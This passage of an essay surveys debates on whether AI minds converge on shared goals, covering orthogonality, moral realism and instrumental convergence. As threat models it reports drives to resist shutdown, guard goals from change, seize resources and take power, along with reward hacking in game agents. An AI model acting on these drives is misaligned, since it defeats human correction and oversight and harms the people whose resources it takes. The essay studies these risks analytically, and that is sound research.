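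Differences can also do harm when one mind ignores something the other values. In an example from Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, the true utility is the amount of happiness plus the amount of beauty, and limited resources force a trade-off between them. The best available world has about 3.32 units of each, or 6.64 in total. A maximizer that values only happiness ends up with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. For someone who values both, that is worse than staying in a world with 3 units of each, but slightly better than a world with 2 of each. In another of Neth's examples, the more valuable feature takes no more resources than the other, so a mind that values both and a mind that values only the more valuable one choose the same world.

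In *But exactly how complex and fragile*, Grace questions how much harm small differences would do in practice. She points out that the usual examples leave out something important entirely, such as consciousness or boredom. A person describing a face by hand might forget the nostrils, but a machine-learning system that has seen many faces usually produces something very face-like. Similarly, she expects learned values to be closer to the originals than written ones. One commenter replied that any maximizer would find and exploit the flaws in what it had learned.

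Both points seem right, but they apply to different amounts of searching. Two minds with similar learned values could work together on ordinary tasks for a long time without seriously disagreeing. It is much less safe to assume that each would like the world the other would build with unlimited power.

### Goals that refer to their holder

Suppose two AIs each have the final goal "that I survive", and there is only one server left to run on. The first AI assigns a utility of 1 to the outcome in which it gets the server and 0 to the outcome in which the second AI does. The second AI assigns these outcomes 0 and 1, respectively. Their utility functions are opposites, even though both AIs would describe their goals in the same words.

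A goal like this is agent-relative, meaning that it refers to its holder. Even exact copies can be rivals if their code contains an instruction like "keep this machine running", because "this machine" refers to a different machine in each copy. To compare two such goals, we replace "I" and "this" with names and check whether both minds rank outcomes the same way. They don't if one mind wants AI 1 to survive and the other wants AI 2 to survive. If both want at least one of the two to survive, their rankings match, and they could toss a coin to decide which one does.

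With two servers, the AIs would have no reason to fight, but they would still have different utility functions. Both would rank the world in which both survive highest, but they would disagree about which of them to save in an emergency. A process that led every mind to value its own survival or wealth as an end in itself would produce as many utility functions as there are minds.

### What makes a goal complicated

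We can measure a goal's complexity in bits by counting the yes-or-no answers in its shortest full description. Inventing a single word for everything humans value wouldn't lower the number much, because the description would have to include a long definition of the word.

Maximizing paperclips is a simple goal by this standard. So is controlling as much matter and energy as possible, or making the reward number in some part of the AI's memory as high as possible. Attempts to give an AI a complicated goal can produce a simple one. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI whose users press a reward button when it pleases them may go on to fill the solar system with ever-larger representations of its total reward. An AI that learned to make humans smile might fill it with tiny smiley faces.

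A simple goal can require complicated behaviour. A paperclip maximizer might have to learn metallurgy, trade on the stock market and negotiate with governments, so complicated plans are not evidence of a complicated goal.

Human values are the standard example of a complicated goal. Muehlhauser and Helm argue for this by imagining an all-powerful genie that will enforce whatever moral theory we give it, literally and forever. If told to minimize human suffering, it would find a painless way to kill everyone. If told to satisfy human desires, it might rewire people to desire nothing except lying on the ground. When people imagine a short theory like these carried out literally, they find that it leaves out something they care about.

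This is decent evidence that human values can't be stated in a sentence, but it doesn't show how long the description would have to be or rule out a short theory that nobody has thought of. The length may have an upper limit. If genes alone determined what people value, the description wouldn't need to be much longer than the human genome, which contains about six billion bits. Culture and experience presumably add to that.

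### Why agreement on a complicated goal needs a cause

Suppose a goal takes k independent yes-or-no choices to specify, and two unconnected minds make each choice as if by tossing a fair coin. They agree on any one choice with probability 1/2, and on all of them with probability 2<sup>−k</sup>. That is about one in a thousand for ten choices and about one in 10<sup>30</sup> for a hundred. If they did match, a third mind would face the same odds of matching them. Even the chance that two minds agree on at least 90 of the 100 choices is less than one in 10<sup>16</sup>.

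If we found two minds with the same complicated goal, we should therefore look for a common cause. Biologists reason this way about ATP synthase, a molecular machine with a freely rotating wheel. *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* explains that ATP synthase is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria because evolution has conserved its genes.

Real choices are not 50/50 like flips of a fair coin. Suppose each mind has a 90% chance of giving the same particular answer to any given question. Two minds then agree on each choice 82% of the time, and the chance that they agree on all 100 rises to about one in 400 million. If each mind's chance is 99%, the chance of full agreement is roughly one in seven. But if unconnected minds favor the same answers to a hundred separate questions, something must make them do so, and that would be a common cause.

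The choices may also depend on one another. If five principles determine all hundred, two minds need to agree only on those five, which will happen one time in 32. The goal was then simpler than it looked, because the five principles and the rules for applying them are a much shorter description of it.

Four main causes could lead different minds to share a utility function. Every good reasoner might discover the same truth about what is worth wanting. Minds could face the same pressures, such as a need for resources or competition from rivals. They could learn from the same data, as language models do when their training text overlaps. Or they could agree to adopt a joint goal.

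Whatever causes the minds to converge has to supply enough detail to determine a complicated utility function. A pressure to acquire resources might make every mind want resources, but it won't settle a hundred unrelated questions about art, friendship and justice. Shared text could settle many of them, because it contains a great deal of detail about what people like and dislike.

If minds shared a goal because they had all discovered the same truth, the goal might not be complicated. Suppose a short method of reasoning led every mind to the goal without using detailed facts about the world. Then "whatever this method leads to" would be a short description of the goal, so the goal would be simple in the strict sense. It might still look intricate to anyone who hadn't done the reasoning, just as the digits of pi look random to someone who doesn't know the formula. For the goal to be complicated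 in the strict sense, the reasoning would have to use a large body of facts, and every mind would have to use the same ones.

A common cause can also be too weak to produce agreement. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post about the space of minds, Phil Goetz objected that shared parts don't make wholes similar. The word "the" appears in both *Hamlet* and English restaurant menus, but that doesn't make them alike. Yudkowsky doubts that even a shared past is enough. He imagines Fred, a man from a remote island who has never heard of AI, studying for years until he can write one. He thinks that if chance events sent Fred's life along different paths, the resulting Freds would probably write different AIs, even though they started as the same man.

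The four causes would also affect different groups of minds. Shared data affects only minds that learned from it, an agreement covers only those that joined it, and shared pressures act only on minds in similar circumstances. Only a truth that every good reasoner discovers could make minds converge when they have no data, circumstances or contact in common.

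## Whether reasoning leads minds to the same final goals

Mathematicians who have never met can prove the same theorem, because whether it follows from the axioms doesn't depend on who is checking. If there were facts of this kind about what is worth wanting, AIs with no data, circumstances or contact in common might still arrive at the same final goals by thinking well. For reason alone to bring them there, five things have to be true:

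1. There are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes.
2. Capable minds discover these truths.
3. Discovering them gives a mind a motive to act on them.
4. That motive outweighs the mind's other motives.
5. The truths are complete enough to fix one ranking of everything a mind might choose between.

The first premise is moral realism. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true, accepted or leaned towards it. Among the same specialists, 41% favoured internalism, the view that moral judgement necessarily motivates, and 45% favoured its rival, externalism. The philosopher Leonard Dung reports these figures in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* The survey had no question about whether people can know moral truths, but Dung thinks few participants in current debates deny that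 they can.

If opinions on realism and internalism were unrelated, about 27% of these specialists would hold both views. The real share is probably lower, since Dung thinks realists are more likely to be externalists.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström combines the first four premises into what he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it and remarks on how benign the universe would be if it were true, since the laws of nature would then guarantee that any sufficiently intelligent arrangement of matter works for the objectively good.

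Some philosophers try to do without moral facts of this kind. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), which *General purpose intelligence* mentions, Alan Gewirth argues that every agent must respect every other agent's freedom and well-being. Roughly, an agent can't pursue anything without some freedom and well-being, so it has to claim a right to them, and consistency then requires it to grant others the same right. A paperclip maximizer could reject an early step in this argument. It needs freedom to make paperclips, but it can want that freedom, and fight for it, without claiming a right to it.

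### Feeling what others feel

The philosopher David Pearce (2019) argues for convergence in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* and offers some support for every premise. He begins with an apparent counterexample. Some sociopaths score well on IQ tests and know that their victims suffer, but don't care.

Pearce replies that they know about the suffering only from the outside. People with mirror-touch synaesthesia feel a touch on their own body when they see someone else being touched. A mind with a far more powerful version of this ability would feel your pain as its own, and could not casually hurt you. Pearce thinks a mind without the ability is ignorant of something real, because a stranger's pain is as much a part of the world as yours. He considers the feeling that the world centres on yourself a delusion, which natural selection favoured because it helped our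 ancestors reproduce.

Pearce calls a mind that understands both the formal and the subjective side of other minds a "full-spectrum superintelligence". In his view, the badness of suffering is a fact that this mind discovers by feeling it, and the feeling also motivates the mind to act. Because the mind has lost the delusion, it has no selfish bias to counter that motive. It ends up maximizing the well-being of all sentient beings, which gives it a single ranking of outcomes.

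G Gordon Worley III objected in the comments that this assumes an AI would understand others the way humans do. Humans may feel for others because they model them with the same machinery they use to model themselves. An AI could use separate machinery to predict others' pain accurately and feel nothing. Another commenter answered that such an AI might well take over the world, but it would not be full-spectrum, because understanding a point of view includes knowing it from the inside.

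That answer protects the argument by narrowing it so that, by Pearce's own account, it doesn't cover an AI running on ordinary computers. In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), he calls digital computers "zombies", meaning that they have no experiences, and expects full-spectrum superintelligence to come from enhanced biological minds. He accepts that somebody might program an unconscious machine to fill the universe with misery.

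The argument may not work for conscious minds either. Someone who feels your pain has a reason to stop feeling it, but can sometimes do so by walking away without helping you. A mind that could edit itself could remove its ability to feel others' pain. A mind that shared every point of view would feel the torturer's pleasure as well as the victim's pain, so it would still need a principle for weighing them. Pearce's principle is to maximize overall well-being, which may be as simple a goal as that of Dai's pleasure-seeking philosopher.

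### What the orthogonality thesis rules out

The best-known opposing view is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. "More or less" allows for a few exceptions: a very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long. Bostrom adds that the thesis is about what is logically possible, so it doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence a chosen goal.

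Hume thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, discovering a moral truth would only add a belief, and the premise that such a discovery motivates by itself would be false. But Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. A belief might motivate an agent, but the agent might also have a standing desire strong enough to override that motivation. A mind might become extremely intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that motivate. Or someone might build a powerful planning system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

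Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this is irrational. Bostrom doesn't dispute that, but points out that the man could still be brilliant at planning, for example at scheduling all his dental work for Tuesdays.

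Armstrong defends a slightly narrower thesis, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence and storing it wouldn't cripple the agent. A goal that took five planets' worth of material to write down, for example, would cripple it. He leaves moral realism aside, because nobody can currently settle it by experiment, and asks what sort of machine could exist.

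He starts with AIXI, a theoretical design that pursues any reward signal about as well as anything could. AIXI can't run on a real computer. But suppose a being with AIXI's powers and some goal G tried to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue G. Unless the being is bound to fail, an intelligent real-world agent with goal G is possible.

Armstrong next considers human-level AIs. If people can build these at all, they could presumably give them goals that some human has had. Those goals vary widely, since humans have included saints, serial killers and people who ate parts of themselves. To reach stranger goals, a designer could combine a capable planner whose overriding goal is to survive with a simple monitor that erases the planner if the number of paperclips stops rising. The planner has to keep that number rising to survive, so the combined system pursues paperclips.

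For superhuman AIs, Armstrong imagines an oracle, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions, attached to a human-level AI with goal G. The AI asks what each of its options would lead to and picks the best one for G, so the pair amounts to a superintelligence with goal G. Every superintelligence has to predict the results of its own actions, so the objection that a wise oracle would refuse to help with an evil plan holds only if nobody could ever take this ability and use it for a different goal.

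In another of his examples, a kind AI agrees to serve a bad goal for one day in return for something wonderful afterwards. At the end of the day, its owners switch it off and start a fresh copy. Anyone who denies that this could work must believe that an algorithm can behave this way if it keeps running afterwards, but that none can if somebody is going to switch it off.

Armstrong says that anyone who denies the thesis must believe that, for some goal G, a highly motivated society with a million years and huge resources could not design an efficient machine that pursues G, and that no training or evolutionary pressure could produce one. They must also believe that a superintelligence would outwit any group of overseers, however careful, and that no trick anyone could think of would ever control it. He admits that the argument from overseers fails against an AI clever enough to fool any group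 of people. Even so, the case as a whole is strong, because it would be very surprising if there were a goal we can describe that no intelligent machine could have.

### From possible to likely

Armstrong argues against the claim that *all* superintelligences of human design would converge on the same goals, so his result is little evidence about whether most of them would. Suppose 99 in 100 would end up with the same goals, but someone determined could still build the other one. Nearly everything Armstrong argues for would be true, and anyone who had predicted convergence would still be right about almost every AI.

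People use the word "orthogonality" for at least three claims. Bostrom and Armstrong argue for the weakest, that intelligent minds with strange goals are possible. A stronger claim is that real AI development is reasonably likely to produce such minds. The strongest is that intelligence and goals are statistically independent, so knowing how intelligent a mind is doesn't help you predict what it wants. Bostrom's picture of intelligence and goals as two axes of a graph makes it easy to confuse the weakest claim with the strongest. So does Armstrong's phrase that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on goals, which could describe what is possible or what is common.

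Someone who makes this slide may then treat an AI's goal as a random draw from all possible goals, hardly any of which are compatible with human survival, but developers don't choose goals at random. They mostly want systems that people can live with, and they may find some goals much easier to produce than others. Bostrom himself says that an AI that counts sand grains would be easier to create than one with human-like values. Learning to predict social behaviour well might also require a machine to acquire something like social feeling.

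So the orthogonality thesis refutes only the claim that convergence is inevitable. Showing that convergence is likely requires an argument about how reasoning changes goals in the minds that people or machines will actually build.

### Routes from intelligence to kindness

Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, examine three ways intelligence might lead to better behaviour. An AI might treat people well because this serves its other goals, acquire a lasting disposition to be benevolent, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They conclude that each route is either insufficient or unlikely to occur unless designers aim for it and certain preconditions are met.

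Lincoln Cannon's summary of a talk by Fox, in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010), says the main problem with kindness as a means to other goals is that it depends on other people's power to monitor, punish and reward. A shopkeeper may be honest because his customers can go elsewhere, but humans may have no similar power over a superintelligence.

A lasting disposition might seem safer, and an AI that needs partners has reason to acquire one they can verify. But an AI powerful enough to take what it wants has little to gain from one.

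An AI that valued human welfare for its own sake would still do so after it stopped needing anyone. Fox argued that neither simple nor complex goals necessarily lead to this. Of the three routes, it is the only one that would directly give different minds a shared final goal, and it is the one that requires moral discovery to change what a mind wants. Fox and Shulman model intelligent behaviour on AIXI, which has no procedure for revising its reward function. Critics of the orthogonality thesis think this kind of model leaves out the ability to revise goals, which they consider the most important one.

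### Whether a general intelligence would question its goal

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to a standard argument that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence. The argument has two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon accept both, but only by reading "intelligence" differently in each. In the first, it means general intelligence, the kind humans have, but at a higher level. In the second, it means only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. They argue that the conclusion doesn't follow because the premises use the word in different senses.

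They illustrate this with a hypothetical super-version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. To become dangerous, it has to think beyond the board and realize, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine capable of these thoughts could not also realize that some things matter more than winning at Go. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to have fun, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon see no principled way to separate the thoughts such a machine could have from those it couldn't.

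Häggström replies that the machine could have all these thoughts, but that it can consider a statement without concluding that it is true. A more intelligent mind is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, for example. The statement that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, is false for this machine if "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go. If it means more violations of the Ten Commandments, the machine can agree with the statement and carry on, because it doesn't care about the Ten Commandments.

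To replace its goal with a better one, a mind also needs a standard for what makes a goal better. Häggström imagines a paperclip maximizer wondering whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It still has its old goal at that point, so it judges each option by how many paperclips would result. Keeping the old goal would lead to more paperclips, except in special cases such as threats and bargains.

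The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above this narrow view and see that ecosystems are worth more. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal would have been to make paperclips until something worthier came along, not to maximize them. He later conceded that this answer is partly circular. It assumes that a mind can have a stable goal like maximizing paperclips, which someone who accepts the Tall Order would deny.

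Häggström's reply is convincing for a mind with one definite final goal that governs all its reasoning, but many minds may not have such a goal. He doubts that humans have clear final goals, and attributes much of our willingness to change direction to confusion about what we want. If training produced a similarly confused AI, it would have no settled standard for rejecting a new goal, and reflection could change its goals a great deal.

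This supports part of Müller and Cannon's case, but it doesn't show that minds would converge. Two confused minds could resolve their confusions in different ways, just as the commuter could break her circle of preferences at three different places. Müller and Cannon conclude only that nobody has yet given a sound version of the risk argument, and they don't claim convergence. For reflection to lead all these minds to the same final goals, there would have to be something for them to discover, and discovering it would have to motivate them.

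### Knowing what is right and caring about it

Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations may depend on each other. Railton cites evidence that psychopaths have cognitive deficits. If he is right, removing a highly intelligent AI's moral abilities would seriously damage its other abilities. Dung replies that this connects intelligence with moral *understanding*, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about goals. For example, a superintelligence could write the world's best ethics papers and still want only paperclips.

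People do seem to change their final goals after thinking about them. Dung suggests that our final goals may be biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we never revise, but this is hard to reconcile with hunger strikes. His better suggestion is that humans and AIs are very different, and that intelligence and final goals may be independent in AIs even if they aren't in humans.

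The argument from internalism starts from the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. If that view is right, and if there are moral truths that a superintelligence would know, it seems to follow that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally.

Dung thinks that this misunderstands internalism. Consider a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent ethical advice but feels no inclination to follow it. Internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but deny that she is making a genuine moral judgement when she says "I ought to help", perhaps because she is only reporting what other people call right. Likewise, if a machine said killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalism would imply that its moral judgements weren't sincere, which Dung says "is not comforting".

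Dung's reply exposes a conflict between the premise that capable minds discover moral truths and the premise that the discovery moves them. If knowing a moral truth requires being moved by it, then knowledge always motivates, but intelligence may not be enough to gain that knowledge. If a mind can know the truth without being moved, intelligence may be enough, but the knowledge need not motivate. A defender of both premises has to find a truth that minds must grasp to be capable at all and can't grasp without caring about it. Pearce thinks suffering is like this. Railton's evidence would point the same way if it held up and extended to motivation, although it comes from human beings.

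A defender could also say that a mind that can't make moral judgements isn't superior to humans in every domain, and so isn't a superintelligence. But this only narrows the definition of "superintelligence". As Bostrom points out, a system that isn't fully rational may still be very powerful, and anyone predicting the future has to take it into account.

Dung adds some positive evidence that intelligence and goals can vary independently. In reinforcement learning, developers can apply the same kind of training to almost any reward function. Systems that play video games often find an exploit that earns points without playing the game properly, such as going in circles indefinitely. A system can evidently become good at earning reward even when the reward isn't for anything sensible. Dung leaves open whether developers could use such a wide variety of rewards to train a system that handles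 the full range of real-world tasks. If only a few kinds of reward could produce such broad ability, broadly capable systems might have more similar goals than game-playing systems do.

### Whether the truth would fix one ranking

Many internalists accept that other motives can outweigh a moral one. An AI might value each paperclip at 1 and, after discovering that human life matters, value each life at 10,000. If it can build a factory that will make a million paperclips but whose fumes will kill 50 people, it will build it, because the paperclips are worth 1,000,000 to it and the lives 500,000. A second AI that values staples in the same way will build a staple factory. Both AIs have discovered the same moral truth and give it some weight, but they have different utility functions.

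The moral motive could also come first without settling everything, since rules against killing and lying leave a lot undecided. If both AIs refuse to kill anyone for any number of paperclips or staples, they will still disagree about which to make whenever morality permits either. Häggström notes that the true morality might allow arbitrary tie-breakers of this kind, in which case minds could end up with different final goals. The moral truth might also contain gaps like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, and then no utility function could represent it.

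Morality might even require minds to have different goals. Many people think that parents ought to put their own children first. If they are right, two perfectly moral parents will have different goals when only one of their children can be saved from a fire, because each ought to save their own.

Some moral theories do rank everything. One is hedonistic utilitarianism, which says to maximize pleasure minus suffering. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of what would happen if this theory were true and a superintelligence acted on it. The AI would have strong reason to turn all available matter, including our bodies, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure. All minds that followed the theory would agree on a final goal, though perhaps a simple one.

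Reason could lead every mind to one *complicated* goal only if moral truth included many separate values and exact rates of exchange between them, such as how much happiness a given amount of beauty is worth. Someone can believe that cruelty is objectively wrong without believing anything like this. The fifth premise is therefore much stronger than moral realism, and the survey of philosophers does not support it.

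### Humans who reflect and minds in general

The most natural evidence for convergence is that people seem to make moral progress by thinking. In *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) judge it unlikely that such progress would bring most people with power to the same view. They write that to produce a very good future, the agreement would have to be widespread and accurate, and it would have to motivate people.

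Moorhouse and MacAskill set a demanding standard for motivation. Suppose Alice helps the poor and believes this is the best thing she can do. If she learned that something else was better, she might still carry on. In that case she cares about the poor, but she isn't trying to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Only people who are trying to do what is best would follow moral arguments wherever they led.

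People today broadly agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this agreement tells us little about people's final goals, because these things are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only the satisfaction of desires will both want to cure diseases. With much more advanced technology, the first might aim for lives of undifferentiated bliss and the second for lives full of achieved ambitions.

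Pressure to conform also produces agreement. In 1890, after intense pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a divine revelation, and the church gave up polygamy. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people have so far done very little moral reflection. Two people who set off from the same spot and walk ten metres must still be close together, but they may not be close after a hundred miles. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest thinking of reflection as at least partly a random walk. In the simplest random walk, where each step goes in a random direction, the typical distance between two walkers grows with the square root of the number of steps, so a hundred times as much reflection would leave two people about ten times as far apart. This model assumes that no truth draws people towards the same views, which is the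 point in dispute. But it does show why agreement after a little reflection is weak evidence that people would agree after much more.

Past moral progress is weak evidence for a similar reason. People with modern values will naturally think history has been moving towards better values. Many reforms also came about because the people who suffered under the old arrangements could protest and strike. Chickens in factory farms can't, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain.

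Superintelligent advisers might reduce moral disagreement, since much of it rests on factual mistakes and bad reasoning. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect AI to correct many of these errors, and they accept that this is some reason for optimism. But they think people with different starting points and ways of reflecting could still end up far apart without making any mistakes. Some people may also have no interest in acting on the conclusions they reach.

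Even if all humans did converge, that would be weak evidence that other minds would. Bostrom observes that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us but had nearly identical brains. Humans share an evolutionary past and have similar emotions, so they might agree because of what they inherited, not because they had discovered a truth that would persuade any mind. Lasting disagreement would be more informative. If careful, well-informed people with almost the same brains still came to different conclusions, it would be hard to believe that reason alone could lead a human and a paperclip maximizer to the same final goals.

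Minds may converge on several final goals, rather than all on one or each on its own. Häggström, developing a suggestion of Armstrong's, pictures a mind's final goal as a point that moves through a space of possible goals as the mind changes. If the Tall Order is true, every path ends at the same point. If the orthogonality thesis describes how goals develop as well as which ones are possible, a path can end almost anywhere. But there could also be a moderate number of end points, each attracting the minds that start near it, and some paths might never settle. Minds that evolved in societies might reach one end point through reflection, while a paperclip maximizer kept its original goal. Which end point an AI reached would then depend on the goals its designers gave it at the start.

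## Shared means and shared ends

In the LessWrong thread on Chalmers's paper, Newsome mentioned a morality that even a paperclip maximizer would converge to. Another commenter replied by proposing "universal instrumental values", arguing that agents serious about a long-term goal will take control of a great deal of space and resources before they do much else, if only to avoid being eaten by aliens. A third participant objected that these values sound instrumental, since the agents would take over the universe to achieve their final goals, whereas Newsome was talking about the final goals themselves converging.

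The objection is correct, but it doesn't settle how many means different minds share, or whether a mind could come to value one of those means for its own sake.

### Omohundro's drives

The commenter's universal instrumental values are much the same as what Omohundro calls drives, tendencies that sufficiently advanced AIs will have unless something counteracts them. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, sorts them into four groups, using a robot whose utility function rewards only winning chess games against good players:

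1. Self-protection. An unplugged robot wins no games, so the robot has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. It also has a reason to store copies of its data in several places and to guard its utility function, because a version of it that also valued checkers would play less chess.
2. Acquiring resources. More computing power helps it find better moves, and money buys chess books and tutors. Nothing in its utility function counts against breaking into computers or robbing banks.
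3. Efficiency. The robot pays for a better search algorithm once and benefits in every later game, so it should look for improvements early.
4. Self-improvement. A robot that understands its own design can rebuild itself to win more games.

This reasoning hardly depends on chess. Suppose one AI wants as many paperclips as possible and another wants as many postage stamps as possible. They need some different materials, such as steel wire for paperclips and gum for stamps, but both need electricity, computers, factories and land. Suppose they share one power station that produces 100 units of energy a day, and each unit makes either 1,000 paperclips or 1,000 stamps. If the paperclip maximizer gets 60 units and the stamp maximizer gets 40, the day's output is 60,000 paperclips and 40,000 stamps. Moving one more unit to the paperclip maximizer adds 1,000 paperclips and removes 1,000 stamps.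 The two AIs therefore rank every division of the energy in opposite orders.

An AI that wants stamps and an AI that wants paperclips would try to get nearly the same things, and this overlap makes them rivals. If making stamps took no electricity, the two would not compete for the power station. If both wanted paperclips and were equally good at making them, neither would care which one got the electricity.

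In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney makes a similar point using the example of a group ordering pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that if any one of them asked for something else, the others would go along with it. Each of them therefore has complete power over the order without taking it from anyone else. Once people want different things and won't defer, one person can be sure of getting her way only if the others can't stop her.

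An observer also can't infer much about agents' ends from the means they share. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of a huge structure of metal pipes and superconducting cables found on a distant planet. You could infer that somebody intelligent had built it, because moving matter and energy efficiently helps with many projects. For the same reason, you couldn't tell whether the builders were making cars or computers.

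The two AIs might behave alike for centuries, doing nothing but expanding. If the paperclip maximizer can double its factories every year, waiting another year before making any paperclips doubles the number it can make later, and the same reasoning applies to the stamp maximizer. But a paperclip maximizer that expanded forever would never make a paperclip, which is the worst result by its own standard. At some point it has to start using its resources to make paperclips, and then the two AIs will behave differently. This will happen sooner if they discount the future, meaning that they give less weight to paperclips or stamps that come later.

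### How far the means converge

The drives follow fairly directly for an AI that only wants as much as possible of one thing. It is less clear whether they follow for most possible goals.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligence called Sia if we knew nothing about her desires except that she acts on them rationally. He represents her desires by giving each possible world a randomly drawn number for how much she likes it. The expected number is the same for every world, each number is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as the same distance below it, and knowing how much Sia likes some worlds doesn't help us predict how much she likes the rest. Each world includes the choice she made, so she might like or dislike taking power itself as well as its results.

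Gallow proves that if Sia has only two options, she is equally likely to prefer either one, even if the options are seizing a power station and leaving it alone. He finds three biases when she has more options or makes a series of choices.

If the random utilities follow a bell curve, one bias is towards options that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an uncertain option is an average over many worlds, so it is usually middling. An option that leads to one definite world is more often very good or very bad, so it is more often the best one available.

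Sia is also biased towards choices that give her more choices later. Suppose she is offered a different prize on each of ten days and can take only one. If the values she places on the ten prizes come from the same distribution, the first prize is her favourite one time in ten, so nine times in ten she will wait.

The remaining bias is towards keeping her desires. Suppose Sia will later choose between A and B, and can first change her desires so that she is certain to choose A. If she keeps them, she gets whichever she now prefers of two worlds, "kept my desires and got A" and "kept my desires and got B". If she changes them, she gets the single world "changed my desires and got A". The values she assigns to these three worlds are all drawn from the same distribution, so the last world is the best of the three a third of the time, and she keeps her desires with probability 2/3.

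Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. A preference for having more choices can even work against survival. In one example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she lives, face the same choice again. Most of her possible plans begin with a round of Russian roulette, so if she picks a plan and sticks to it, she will probably play. Gallow also points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. If Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to develop advanced technology would delay the delivery.

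Much of this depends on how Gallow samples Sia's desires. Knowing that Sia would love a world with a million paperclips would give us no information about how she would feel about one with a million and one. Few of the goals people worry about AI having are like that. Arbital considers goals that someone could write as a computer program of 20 to 1,000 bits, and calls a strategy convergent if the best available plan for at least 90% of them seems to involve it. A program that short can't list a separate number for each of countless worlds, so many of these goals will contain patterns such as "more is better", and more resources help with those. But the judgement that a strategy meets the 90% threshold rests on intuition, whereas Gallow gives proofs.

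Tarsney also starts from random goals but reaches a more favourable result, partly because his agent cares only about final outcomes, and different paths can lead to the same one. He assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and prefers some outcomes to others, that any outcome is as likely as any other to get a given utility, and that no utility function is ruled out in advance. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries.

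Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely to choose one position over another if the first offers every lottery the second does and some others. Survival roughly fits this description, since a living agent can either act or remain as inactive as a dead one. If the first position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, even if reaching it carries a small enough risk of a bad outcome.

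Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one prefers the first position, where it is certain to get what it wants, to the second, where its chance is 11/12. An agent that is happy with only one outcome prefers the second, because 1/4 is better than 1/9. Which position is more powerful, in a sense that predicts behaviour, therefore depends on how many outcomes the agent is happy with.

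The ambiguity disappears at the extreme of power, because no agent can do better than a position from which it can bring about any outcome it likes. Tarsney shows that near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. His results are therefore most informative about an AI with a good chance of taking over completely. They may predict little about an AI with many rivals, for which seeking power carries great risks and rules out other good things.

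The philosopher David Thorstad thinks these arguments must establish much more to support fears of catastrophe. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

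His main target is a theorem that the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a simple illustration, an agent can enter one of two rooms or shut down, and it can't go back. Each room contains several states the agent can move between, while shutdown is a single permanent state. The theorem shows that if we shuffle the rewards among the states, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour entering a room as favour shutting down, because a room has more states that could receive a high reward.

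Thorstad replies that an agent acts on the values it has, even if a shuffled version of them would lead it to act differently. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he nearly became one, because his upbringing didn't assign the numbers at random. An AI's training doesn't assign values at random either.

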